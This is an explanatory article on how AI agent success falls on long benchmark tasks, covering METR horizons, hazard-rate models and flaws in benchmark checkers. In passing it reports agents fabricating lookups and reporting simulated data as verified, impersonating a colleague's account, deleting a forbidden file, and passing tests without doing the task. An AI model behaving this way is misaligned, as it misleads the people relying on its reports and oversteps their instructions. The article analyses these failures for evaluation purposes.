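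One likely reason, which the averages don't show, is that FeatureBench excludes any task that needs fewer than about 100 lines of code, whereas SWE-EVO includes some small releases. The releases that agents completed most often combined an average of 1.67 pull requests, which are sets of changes that developers propose and review together. Those that no agent completed, about 64 percent of the total, combined an average of 14.84. This is better evidence than the drop from SWE-bench that bigger jobs are harder, because the agents, harnesses and pass rule were the same for small and large releases. The larger releases may still have been harder for other reasons, such as vaguer release notes.

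A small experiment by Zhou and colleagues points to one of those other reasons. They repeated 30 FeatureBench tasks but let the agents see the tests in advance. Gemini 3 Pro's success rate rose from 10 to 60 percent and GPT-5.1-Codex's from 20 to 63 percent, although they had to write the same amount of code. An agent that can see the tests can find out what the code should do and keep correcting it until it works. These agents could evidently write hundreds of lines across many files, but without the tests they often misjudged what the code had to do or failed to notice that it didn't work. The 60 percent may overstate Gemini's ability, since an agent can write code that satisfies the visible tests and little else. Raising Gemini's step limit from 50 to 500 helped much less, taking it from two completed tasks to three.

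The errors in Opus 4.5's failed runs fit this explanation. Many of its programs crashed because they used a name that Python couldn't find, often after the agent had edited one file without updating another. The agent also tended to guess how code in another file worked instead of opening the file. Its failed runs were rarely one small mistake away from success. On average, they passed only about 36 percent of the target tests, a figure calculated from its 11.0 percent completion rate and its 43.3 percent average across all tasks.

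On SWE-EVO, GPT-5 rarely had trouble with syntax or tools. A smaller model labeled its failures and attributed more than 60 percent of them to misreading the instructions. Le and colleagues had not yet checked those labels against human judgment.

### Ninety minutes at the command line

*Terminal-Bench* (Merrill et al., 2026) covers work that people do by typing commands, such as configuring a system or training a model. When version 2.0 came out with 89 tasks, the best agents scored below 65 percent. Most attempts took less than 20 minutes. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li et al., 2026) has 46 much longer tasks in the same format.

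Many of these tasks start with a project that Li and colleagues broke on purpose, such as a program that should detect extreme events in climate data. The agent has to find and repair the faults. It can run a few simple checks, but most of the credit depends on hidden tests with more awkward inputs, including renamed fields, missing values and rotated images. The grader scores each part of the task from 0 to 1, and the agent passes if the weighted average is at least 0.95.

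Grok 4.5 did best of the 17 models, passing 13 of the 46 tasks (28.3 percent). The mean pass rate was 6.4 percent. If a pass required a perfect score, Grok 4.5 would fall to 19.6 percent and the mean to 3.2 percent.

The average run lasted 88.9 minutes, which mostly reflects the 90-minute limit. Li and colleagues sorted 660 of the failed runs by how they ended, and in 79 percent the agent was still working when time ran out. More time might have helped some of them succeed, as extra steps did for Claude Opus 4.6 on the long web tasks in Odysseys. But the runs that hit the limit had average scores of only 0.10 to 0.35, depending on the model. At a steady pace, even an agent that reached 0.35 in 90 minutes would need more than four hours in total to finish. The time limit also penalises models whose servers respond slowly, however well they plan.

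GPT-5.6 Sol passed 15.2 percent of the long tasks and 34.6 percent of the ordinary benchmark, Terminal-Bench 3.0, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a leaderboard page that also lists top scores on other benchmarks. This 19-point gap is much smaller than the drops from SWE-bench Verified because 34.6 percent is already a low score. Terminal-Bench's developers have replaced its tasks with harder ones as models improved. Claude Opus 5.5 has the leading score on version 4.0, 64.8 percent, but Li and colleagues didn't test that newer model. Comparing its score with Grok 4.5's 28.3 percent would mix the effect of longer tasks with the difference between the two models.

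Some benchmark developers also choose tasks because agents fail them. Li and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Pro repeatedly on their tasks and adjusted them until they were difficult but solvable. Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index* is stricter and keeps a task only if three leading models, each running in two harnesses, succeed in at most 6 of 18 attempts. This rule limits those models' initial success rate to 33 percent, whatever share of ordinary terminal work they can do.

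### Office projects and everyday errands

In *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced 91 tasks from four simulated business projects. Agents produce financial models, board presentations and similar documents from nearly 2,000 files, including exports of more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages. Some of the files contradict each other.

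The projects are set over several weeks, but the agents do each task in a separate run, and Claude Opus 4.8 took about 24 minutes per task. Each run starts without the agent's earlier submissions, so a mistake in one week of a project doesn't carry over into later weeks.

Even so, Claude Fable 5, the best model at launch in June 2026, met every criterion on only about 3 percent of the 91 tasks. On 31 tasks, no model scored above 50 percent. One cause is the amount of reading. The stronger models met about 55 percent of the criteria that depended only on the instructions and about 40 percent of those that required five or more files. But they still missed nearly half of the criteria that required no searching. Artificial Analysis found that weaker models often missed relevant files or produced nothing usable, while stronger ones more often overlooked a requirement.

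Newer models now lead Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* leaderboard. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has 1,811 points and Claude Opus 5.5 has 1,796, with overlapping margins of error. These are Elo ratings, which rank models through head-to-head comparisons, combined here with the share of criteria met. A higher rating is good evidence that one model's work is better than another's, but it doesn't measure how many documents were ready to use.

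Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that strong benchmark results have not led to useful deployment in many professions because benchmarks rarely test sustained work. Their benchmark, *Agents' Last Exam*, covers a wider range of professions, with tasks from 55 fields that include calculating legal fees from a billing register and laying out a circuit board. Programs grade the results against hidden answers, with no language model as judge.

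People can quote very different scores from this one benchmark. The average agent fully completed 2.6 percent of the hardest group of tasks, according to *Agents' Last Exam*. The best agent at launch, GPT-5.5 in a harness called Codex, scored about 26 percent overall, as Snorkel AI's *Agents’ Last Exam* reported. By November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon was completing 45.9 percent of a revised set of 122 tasks. Better models explain some of the rise from 26 to 46 percent, but so may the change of tasks. Two models have scores on both the revised set and an earlier set of 147 tasks, which Snorkel AI's archived *Agents' Last Exam* leaderboard records:

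| Model and harness | 147 tasks: completed | 147 tasks: partial score | 122 tasks: completed | 122 tasks: partial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 38.2% | 63.2% | 43.4% | 71.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 34.2% | 59.3% | 42.6% | 73.1% |

Both models' scores rose without any new model release, and Opus 5.5's lead in completed tasks shrank from 4.0 points to 0.8. A chart that compared one model's result on 147 tasks with another's on 122 would create or hide a gap for reasons unrelated to either model. The current ranking is also uncertain, because the standard error of the top score is about 4.5 points and the top six entries are within five points of each other.

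Some of the progress on long tasks is real, though. OSWorld 2.0 still has 108 tasks, and its top score at 500 steps rose from 20.6 percent in June to 44.3 percent. Claude Opus 5 holds that score on Snorkel AI's list.

*ShellBench* (2026) tests agents on personal errands instead of professional projects. It has 100 tasks involving emails, calendars, receipts and chats, some with outdated information or phishing messages. Across 12 models and five harnesses, GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 62.5 percent. The researchers ran every task three times, and Astra succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which summarises a TechCrunch report.

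The harness affected scores here too. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56 percent in a harness called Pi and 38.1 percent in Claude Code. Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in Pi but lost to it in Claude Code, so the models' ranking also depended on the harness. The researchers didn't test several of the companies' own consumer products, which may perform differently.

OpenAI reported a much higher score for Astra, 80 percent, on its own test of everyday tasks, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*. Users proposed the tasks and wrote the grading criteria, but OpenAI was testing its own model. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the tasks differ and the 80 percent may be the average share of criteria met. That would make it a partial score, which can't be compared with ShellBench's success rate.

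### A report that meets 19 of 20 criteria

The office benchmarks with the lowest scores require an agent to meet every criterion. A public example, from Artificial Analysis' *AA Briefcase Lite*, simulates due diligence, the investigation of a company before an investment. One task is to write a one-page overview of the company's market. The template's name suggests that an investment committee will read the page before a meeting.

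The agent submits a PDF and the LaTeX source file that generates it. One criterion covers only the form of the document. The agent fails it if the source file doesn't compile, if the compiled result differs from the submitted PDF, or if the text runs onto a second page. The page can't be larger than A3, which stops an agent from fitting several pages of text onto one large sheet. Other criteria concern the content, such as how the market divides between sales channels.

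Suppose the overview has 20 criteria and two agents each miss one. The first gets all the facts right but lets the last two lines of a table spill onto a second page, which a colleague could fix in a minute. The second produces an otherwise perfect single page with the wrong market share, which could affect an investment. Both agents score zero on binary completion and 95 percent on an unweighted partial score, so the client can't use either measure to tell which document is dangerous.

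If its errors are independent, an agent that meets each criterion 95 percent of the time has a 36 percent chance (0.95^20) of meeting all 20, so it will also fail most such tasks. The table shows how this chance changes with the number of criteria.

| Chance of meeting each criterion | All of 10 | All of 20 | All of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 12% | 1.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 67% |

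Real errors are unlikely to be independent. Whether an agent understands the assignment may determine whether it misses ten criteria or none. As with the checkpoints in OSWorld 2.0, the average share of criteria met is therefore a poor guide to how often the whole document is right.

### Whether the strict standard is fair

An all-criteria standard makes sense from the client's side. A client who receives a document that meets 19 of 20 criteria doesn't know which one is missing and has to check all 20, which for a legal or financial document could take almost as long as writing it. The agent often can't point out the missing one, because it treats the task as finished. Li and colleagues counted 14 runs in which an agent stopped on its own with at least 0.75 of the credit but without passing. On one legal task, seven models stopped with between 0.80 and 0.87 of the credit and about 20 minutes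 left.

Some work is also worth little until it is complete. A circuit board with one missing connection may not work. In 79.5 percent of cases on one ShellBench task, agents produced a schedule that didn't allow for picking up a child from school. That schedule would be of little use to a parent, even if the rest of it was correct.

The standard is harder on agents than it first appears because the score depends on how finely the criteria are divided. Under the independence assumption, splitting 20 criteria into 40 that are each just as easy to miss would cut the completion rate from 36 to 13 percent without making the agent's work any worse. This is one reason why scores of 3 percent on AA-Briefcase and 45.9 percent on Agents' Last Exam don't show that one set of work is 15 times as hard as the other. Grading errors also add up, so a grader that wrongly rejects 1 percent of correct items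 would fail about 18 percent of perfect documents with 20 criteria. A human score on the same criteria would make the 3 percent much easier to interpret, since a good analyst's first draft may not satisfy every expectation of a senior colleague either.

Li and colleagues also argue for partial credit because binary scoring discards information. Ten of their 17 models never earned a perfect score, so binary scoring would rank them equally. One of these, Kimi K2.6, reached 0.94 on one task and about 0.9 on three others. Across all models, runs that scored between 0.75 and 0.95 outnumbered passes 90 to 50.

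This is a good argument for reporting partial scores, but it doesn't show that agents are usually close to finishing. Those 90 runs were only 12 percent of the failures, and 241 runs earned less than 0.05. Newer models look somewhat better on Agents' Last Exam. Assuming Gemini 4 Carbon earned full credit on the tasks it completed, it averaged 58 percent on the others. Many of those would still fail with a slightly lower pass mark.

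Some benchmarks avoid the choice by treating certain mistakes as disqualifying. On SWE-EVO, Le and colleagues give partial credit for each target test the agent gets to pass, but none if it breaks anything that worked before. In Artificial Analysis's version of a legal benchmark, a document that meets every criterion still gets no credit if it contains a serious invented claim. This matters because, on ShellBench, about 10 percent of the attempts that generally produced the right result still missed a safety requirement.

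This approach seems fairer to both sides than counting all criteria equally. It protects the client from errors that would make the work harmful, and it gives the agent credit for work that someone can easily finish. Someone still has to decide which criteria are essential. In the market overview, the correct market share is clearly essential, but the one-page limit probably isn't, unless the committee will only read one page.

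## Why success falls as tasks get longer

Tasks with more steps are harder to complete for the same reason that 20 criteria are harder to meet than ten. If an agent gets each step right with probability p and never repairs a mistake, its chance of getting through n steps is p^n. At 99 percent per step, it would complete 74 percent of 30-step tasks, which is roughly how many steps agents took on the first OSWorld. It would complete 4 percent of tasks with 318 steps, the average for Claude Opus 4.7 on OSWorld 2.0. The agent is equally good at every step in both cases, so a 70-point drop doesn't necessarily mean that it lacks a skill long tasks require.

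| Success per step | 30 steps | 100 steps | 318 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 74% | 37% | 4% |
| 99.5% | 86% | 61% | 20% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 90% | 73% |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 99% | 97% |

Low scores on long benchmarks can also rise quickly for this reason. Halving the per-step error rate from 1 to 0.5 percent adds 12 points to the score at 30 steps but multiplies the score at 318 steps by five. Cutting it from 1 to 0.1 percent raises the score from 74 to 97 percent on the short tasks and from 4 to 73 percent on the long ones. Someone who watched only the short benchmark could easily miss how much more the agent can now do.

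### Testing the formula on OSWorld

Claude Opus 4.8 has scores on both editions of OSWorld, which allows a rough test of the formula. It passed 83.5 percent of tasks in OSWorld-Verified. If its runs took about 30 steps, like those of other agents, the formula implies that it got 99.4 percent of steps right. On OSWorld 2.0, it took about 190 actions per task when it had to send them one at a time and 482 when it could send several at once.

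| Actions per task on OSWorld 2.0 | Predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| About 190, sent one at a time | 32% | 18.5% |
| 482, sent in batches | 6% | 20.6% |

The prediction is too high in one row and too low in the other. The batched result is the bigger problem for the formula, because both rows used the same model and tasks. Starting from 18.5 percent at 190 actions, the formula predicts about 1 percent at 482, but the score rose slightly. The number of actions evidently depends on how an agent works as well as on the task's length. Repeated failures also add actions, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) notes that they can turn a task of 20 operations into a run of 80.

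The prediction also depends heavily on why the agent failed the short tasks. Suppose, as a worst case, that the corrected edition still had as many faulty tasks as the original, about one in ten, and that no agent could pass them. Opus 4.8 would then have passed 93 percent of the sound tasks, which implies 99.75 percent per step. The formula would predict 62 percent at 190 actions and 30 percent at 482, instead of 32 and 6 percent. A score near the ceiling of a short benchmark is therefore a poor basis for predicting results on long tasks, because the prediction depends entirely on the few tasks the agent failed.

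Even with the right inputs, the formula would underestimate success because agents can repair mistakes. An agent that makes an error on 1 percent of steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten would do as well as one that makes errors on 0.1 percent of steps and fixes none. It would complete 73 percent of 318-step tasks, compared with 4 percent if it fixed no errors.

Errors also cluster in certain tasks. Suppose an agent makes errors on 0.1 percent of the steps in half of its tasks and on 2 percent of the steps in the other half. It passes 76 percent of 30-step tasks, and the formula predicts from this score that it will pass 5 percent of 318-step tasks. It actually passes 36 percent, because it still completes most of the long tasks in the easier half while failing nearly all the others.

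Finally, steps differ in difficulty. An agent rarely fails to save a file, but it often fails to notice that a new message has changed the rules of the task. A 300-step task with one such change may be easier than a 30-step task with five.

### A half-life for AI agents

Counting human minutes instead of the agent's actions avoids some of these problems. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last, calls this chance the hazard rate. A constant hazard rate produces the same curve as radioactive decay. If h is the agent's half-life, its chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes is

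success = 2^(−t/h).

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50 percent chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25 percent chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This is how Ord explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't do two days' work by doing it twice. Dividing a task more finely doesn't change the risk, because six 10-minute tasks that must all succeed are as likely to fail as one 60-minute task.

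Ord compared this curve with data on 170 tasks from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents. It fitted roughly as well overall as the curve METR had used, though better for some models and worse for others, and it had one fewer parameter. He judged the fit from the charts and called for a formal statistical comparison. He also took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

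People did better on long tasks than a half-life would predict. In METR's data they succeeded on about 50 percent of tasks of an hour and a half, which implies about 6 percent at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20 percent. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting failed subtasks, but he also points out that the human curve combines people of different ability. If each person had a constant hazard rate but some had much lower rates than others, the combined curve would fall more slowly than a single half-life predicts.

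A half-life estimated from one benchmark does not predict success on another. Opus 4.8 scored 83.5 percent on OSWorld-Verified, where the median task takes a newcomer about two minutes. That score implies a half-life of about seven minutes. At that rate, the agent would complete one in 10,000 tasks that take 1.6 hours, the median for OSWorld 2.0, but it completed one in five. Allowing for one impossible task in ten raises the prediction only to 2 percent. The agent's failures on short tasks must therefore have come largely from causes that don't build up with time, such as unclear instructions or programs it handles badly.

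### METR's time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page METR updates as it tests new models, explains how it estimates an agent's time horizon. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals who average about five years' experience to complete them as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. It uses estimates for some tasks because it has no reliable times for them.

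The agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its success rate. This is an S-shaped curve when task length is on a logarithmic scale. In terms of human time t and the 50 percent horizon h, it has the form

success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where β sets how steeply success falls. The 50 percent horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent, and the 80 percent horizon is the length at which it crosses 80 percent. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, these were 59 and 15 minutes. GPT-5's 50 percent horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

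METR has too few long tasks to measure the newest models reliably. In January, METR (2026) reported that it had enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An evaluator can't locate the length at which an agent starts to fail if few of the tasks are longer than that. At that point, METR also hadn't published horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, so their OSWorld 2.0 results can't be checked against them.

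The two hours in a two-hour horizon are how long the task takes a person, not how long an agent works unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The figure also assumes someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, because METR's testers lacked the background knowledge that people have in their own jobs. An employee who knew the code might need much less time.

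When an agent succeeds at 50 percent of tasks of a given length, its chance of success can still vary widely from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at about a third and gets mixed results on the rest.

METR reports 50 percent horizons because they are the easiest to estimate, but actual work often requires a much higher success rate. Ord's half-life model puts the 80 percent horizon at 0.32 times the 50 percent horizon, the 90 percent horizon at about a seventh and the 99 percent horizon at about a seventieth. When he wrote, horizons were doubling about every seven months. He calculated that at this pace the 99 percent horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50 percent horizon.

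The same data are consistent with a very different account of why long tasks are hard. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, an online essay that responds to Ord, treats a task's duration as a difficulty rating, like a chess opponent's rating. A player's chance of winning is the player's strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. If the agent's strength is its horizon, h, and the opponent's strength is the task's duration, t, the agent's chance of success is h/(h + t), which is METR's curve with β equal to one. The 80 percent horizon is then a quarter of the 50 percent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50 percent horizon is 59 minutes, this predicts an 80 percent horizon of about 15 minutes, which is closer to METR's figure of 15 than the half-life model's prediction of 19. The match is weak evidence, though, because METR reads its 80 percent figures off a curve of the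 same family.

On this account, a four-hour task is harder than a one-hour task, but not necessarily because more small steps have to go right. If long tasks are hard because any one of many steps can go wrong, better error checking is the obvious way to improve agents. But if they are harder in some other way, perhaps because they require more expertise, an agent could check every step and still fail.

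### Whether the risk falls as a task goes on

Ord gave up the assumption of a constant hazard rate within a year. In a February 2026 essay, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he credits a new analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. This curve has an extra parameter, k, which equals one if the hazard rate is constant and is below one if the rate falls over time. Hamilton found values significantly below one for every model, clustered around 0.6, and a value of about 0.37 for humans.

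These curves match only at 50 percent. The table shows what each one implies for an agent with a 50 percent horizon of two hours.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on 8-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 39 minutes | 104 seconds | 6% |
| Logistic, β = 1 | 30 minutes | 73 seconds | 20% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 18 minutes | 6 seconds | 20% |

If people and agents both had a two-hour horizon, the human value of k would put people's success on eight-hour tasks at about 31 percent. People would therefore outperform agents on very long tasks but do worse on very short ones.

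The logistic and Weibull curves fit METR's data about equally well, with the logistic slightly ahead, but in Hamilton's fits the Weibull's 99 percent horizon is one-twentieth of the logistic's. Ord concludes that 99 percent horizons are deeply uncertain, and the table supports his conclusion. A published two-hour horizon is therefore not a good reason to delegate a job that has to succeed 99 times out of 100. To reduce the uncertainty, METR would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could then distort the result.

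Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that horizon curves can't show that an agent's hazard rate falls during a task, which would make an agent that had survived the first hour safer in the second. The curve compares different tasks, each at a single length, so it doesn't show how the risk changes during any one of them. In the earlier example of an agent with easy and hard tasks, the error rate never changed within a task, yet the agent did much better at 318 steps than its score at 30 steps implied, because it passed mostly easy tasks at that length. Someone who saw only the averages could mistake this for a risk that falls as the work goes on. Ord had raised the same possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao proves that a logistic curve with β below one is compatible with hazard rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task. When β is exactly one,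 constant and rising rates are still possible, but his model rules out falling ones.

Repeated runs help separate these cases. If the hazard rate is constant, four successes in a row at a one-hour task are as likely as one success at a four-hour task with the same risk per minute. The horizon for four successes out of four should therefore be a quarter of the ordinary horizon. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which it averages about 1/2.3 to 1/2.4 of the ordinary horizon across models. Making a task four times as long thus seems to reduce an agent's chances more than requiring it to succeed at the original task four times in a row.

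One explanation is that mistakes compound, making an agent more likely to fail as the task goes on. Another is that a task that takes a person four times as long is more than four times as hard for an agent. Zhao acknowledges that METR's data fit both. Repeated runs could also agree for an uninteresting reason, such as a server problem that affects all runs launched together.

To reduce this last risk, Zhao compared runs from separate batches. In METR's older data, results for all five leading models pointed to a rising hazard rate, or at least ruled out an average rate that is constant or falling. In the newer data, this was true of three of the five models with enough runs. When he used only tasks with measured human times, without separating batches, it was true of none of the ten models. All of these results assume that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which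 no one can check from the data. The paper is also a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation, although Zhao says he checked the proofs. It gives good reason to doubt that the hazard rate falls, but only weak evidence that it rises.

### What happens when researchers lengthen a task

A more direct method is to start with tasks an agent can do and make them longer. Zhao lists work by Sinha and colleagues on long execution among the controlled experiments that study errors this way. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) use this method in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* with a benchmark called HORIZON. They collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms.

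A task's length here is the smallest number of actions a perfect agent would need. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200, for example, has a length of eight, even if an actual agent clicks wrong links and takes more. Counting the actions an agent actually takes can give different lengths for the same tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, the same tasks took one model 190 or 482 actions.

For the web and operating-system tests, Wang and colleagues started with tasks that GPT-5-mini had completed in a baseline run. They lengthened operating-system and database tasks by inserting necessary steps, such as permission checks or extra filters. They lengthened web and robot-arm tasks by joining several independent tasks into one. In a combined web task, an agent might have to find out what customers think of a brush, how much the latest cancelled order cost and how much the latest pending order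 cost.

Success fell in all four settings, usually slowly at first and then sharply. Web agents collapsed after only a little lengthening, while operating-system and database agents held up longer. The robot-arm results show how steep the fall can be:

| Length of robot-arm task | GPT-5-mini | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 92.6% | 96.3% |
| Second level | 40.7% | 25.9% |
| Third level | 25.9% | 11.1% |
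| Longest | 7.4% | 3.7% |

If each level added one subtask as easy as the first, the compounding formula would predict 74 percent for GPT-5-mini and 86 percent for Claude at the longest level. The measured percentages are consistent with only about nine tasks per level, each run three times, so the exact values are uncertain. But a fall from 93 to 7 percent is too large to be due to chance.

A more likely reason the results are worse than the formula predicts is that combining subtasks creates new ways to fail. In one run, the agent picks up a cube and then tries to grasp a second one with the same gripper, a mistake it could not have made in a task with one cube. It could do each part, but it didn't keep track of how the first part had changed the situation for the second. Failure to recover from errors can't explain the gap, because the formula already assumes that agents never recover.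 The robot-arm agents also had no opportunity to recover, because they wrote a complete plan in advance and the simulator carried it out.

Something similar happened in a web run where the agent had to report the total of a cancelled order. At step 32 it found the right amount, $365.42, but decided to visit the Video Games category before reporting it. It never reported the amount, and the run ended at the 60-step limit.

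HORIZON isolates the effect of length better than a comparison between OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0, because the type of task, the environment and the models stay the same. Its starting scores may still be too high, because the selected tasks are ones an agent has just passed, including some it passed by luck. Scores would then fall somewhat on a second attempt even if the tasks stayed the same length. The joined tasks also test only one kind of length. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because people could divide them up and work in parallel. By this standard, HORIZON's web tasks are several short errands in one run, and they mainly test whether the agent can keep track of them all.

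Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer, and that stronger models alone are unlikely to fix them. Their evidence is weaker for this than for the fall in success itself. A language model assigned the causes of failure, and its labels agreed well with one person's on a check of 40 failed runs. The overall breakdown groups failures by type of work, not by task length. Memory limits, forgotten constraints and false assumptions together make up 27.5 percent of the failures, so memory problems alone account for less than that. The study also covers only two models, neither now among the strongest, so it can't show how much a better model would help.

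Their distinction between two kinds of forgetting is more useful. Sometimes the information is gone because the run has outgrown the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. In other cases the instruction is still there but the agent ignores it, as when an agent told not to touch sensitive system files later deletes one. A larger context window would help only with the first problem. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) argue in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, that researchers often confuse the number of steps in a task with the amount of text a model can read and with a system's ability to keep information between sessions. A harness can carry an agent through a long task with a short context window by summarising earlier steps, although the summary may leave out a fact that matters later.

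### Where long runs go wrong

An agent that fails at step 90 may have made the mistake much earlier. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues looked for the earliest fault that led to failure in each of 95 failed runs from six systems, most of them teams of agents answering research questions. In the 88 runs where the fault's timing could be measured, it typically came 18 percent of the way through. Of all 95 faults, 42 percent were wrong decisions made with adequate information, and 26 percent were fabrications, such as falsely claiming to have looked something up.

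One case from another set of runs shows how an early error can ruin the rest of a run. An agent in a simulated software company has to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renames the account it is using to "Alex Turner" instead of looking up Turner's account, and sends the question to a different colleague. The agent spends the last 81 turns of the run reporting that no answer has come.

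In 72 percent of the failed runs, evidence against the error appeared before the run ended. Agents acted on it in only seven of these 68 runs. In 19, they acknowledged it and carried on. One agent, for example, noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Agents responded in some way in 34 runs, most often by making a new plan or trying again. None of these responses fully removed the error, often because the new plan kept the false belief behind the old one. Returning to an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In most of the others, the agent would have followed the same bad plan again.

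These results fit the idea that agents fail at long tasks because they don't repair early mistakes, but the sample makes repairs look rarer than they are because it contains only failed runs. An agent that fixed an error would often have gone on to succeed, so its run would not be in the sample. Measuring how often agents recover would require tracing successful runs as well.

The faults also appear early partly because of the method. Wang and colleagues deliberately looked for the earliest fault, and a failing agent can prolong a run. A mistake at step 10 appears about a tenth of the way through if the agent then waits for 81 turns, but halfway through if the agent stops at step 20. Many of the runs also weren't long, with a median of nine steps among the 59 runs in the sample's shorter group.

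A language model did all the annotation, and the study doesn't report checking it against human annotators using the same protocol. Humans had labeled the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and the model's choice was within one step of theirs in 59 percent of those. The two labels don't have to match, because a decisive mistake can follow from an earlier false assumption. The broad pattern of early errors and ignored evidence is plausible, but the percentages are less certain than they look.

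### When human time is a poor guide to difficulty

METR's curves and Ord's half-life both rely on the assumption that tasks taking people longer are harder for agents. This is true on average in METR's collection, but there are many exceptions. Ord notes that people can quickly solve some spatial puzzles that AI systems can't, and that routine calculations that would take a person a very long time are quick for AI systems. OSWorld 2.0 also has many tasks that are quick for people and hard for agents.

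The relationship between task length and success also varies by field. METR found that time horizons grew at similar rates across several domains but differed in length. It expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. An agent with a horizon of several hours in programming could therefore have a horizon of minutes in a job that depends on reading diagrams or moving a mouse accurately.

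Even within one field, tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty that how an analyst handles the variation can change the result. Zhao describes an analysis by Moss that gave each of METR's tasks its own difficulty in addition to its human time. This moved the 80 percent horizon by about a factor of ten, because an agent's chance of passing a typical one-hour task can differ greatly from its average over all one-hour tasks. If an agent nearly always passes seven tasks out of ten and never passes the other three, its chance on a typical task is close to 100 percent, but its average is about 70 percent. One hour is then well within its 80 percent horizon by the first measure but beyond it by the second.

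Human time also doesn't measure how messy a task is. METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, and most allow automatic scoring. Much real work involves other people, incomplete instructions and results that only an experienced person can judge. METR reports that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when it assessed their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. In the second comparison, the tasks stay the same length, but some work that passed automatic scoring fails under the different standard.

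The expense claim on OSWorld 2.0 took hundreds of steps and was complicated by a new email and an inconsistency in the records. An experiment could separate the effect of length from the effect of these complications by giving agents the same claim with and without them, and then with two receipts instead of five. Without such a comparison, it is easy to blame the number of steps for failures that would also have happened in a much shorter task.

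## Errors, leaks and shortcuts in the tests themselves

An agent can also fail because the test is wrong. Auditors look for three faults. A checker that rejects correct work lowers the score, while one that accepts wrong work raises it. Contamination also raises the score, because a model that saw a task's solution in training may reproduce an answer it could not have worked out.

A task from Django, a framework for building websites in Python, shows how a checker can reject correct work. The task is to stop a date form from crashing when someone submits an enormous year. The hidden test passes only code that returns the exact text "0-0-0", which appears nowhere in the bug report. A programmer could reasonably return the values as the user entered them, as the form already does with other invalid dates. This stops the crash but fails the test, as Aggarwal and Hu (2026) point out in *Spec-Test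 Coverage Gap*. SWE-bench takes its tests from the original repair, and the developers who wrote them mostly wanted to confirm that their own code worked.

Overly strict checkers in a hard benchmark make the gap between its scores and those on an easy benchmark look bigger than it is, while overly strict checkers in the easy benchmark make the gap look smaller.

### Mistakes in ten popular benchmarks

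Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) set two conditions for a trustworthy score in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the checker passes the agent's work if and only if the work is correct. Of the ten benchmarks they assessed, seven had flaws in task validity and seven had flaws in outcome validity.

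Some of the flaws made tests much too easy to pass. τ-bench, a customer-service test, includes requests that an agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. For these, its checker only confirms that the booking stayed the same, so an agent that does nothing passes 38 percent of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35 percent. Only 6 percent of the retail tasks are of this kind, so GPT-4o's retail score of about 61 percent is less suspect. KernelBench, a test of code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its checker varied the numbers in the input but never the shape of the data. Another programming benchmark gave agents access to its tests, so an agent could score 100 percent without solving any tasks.

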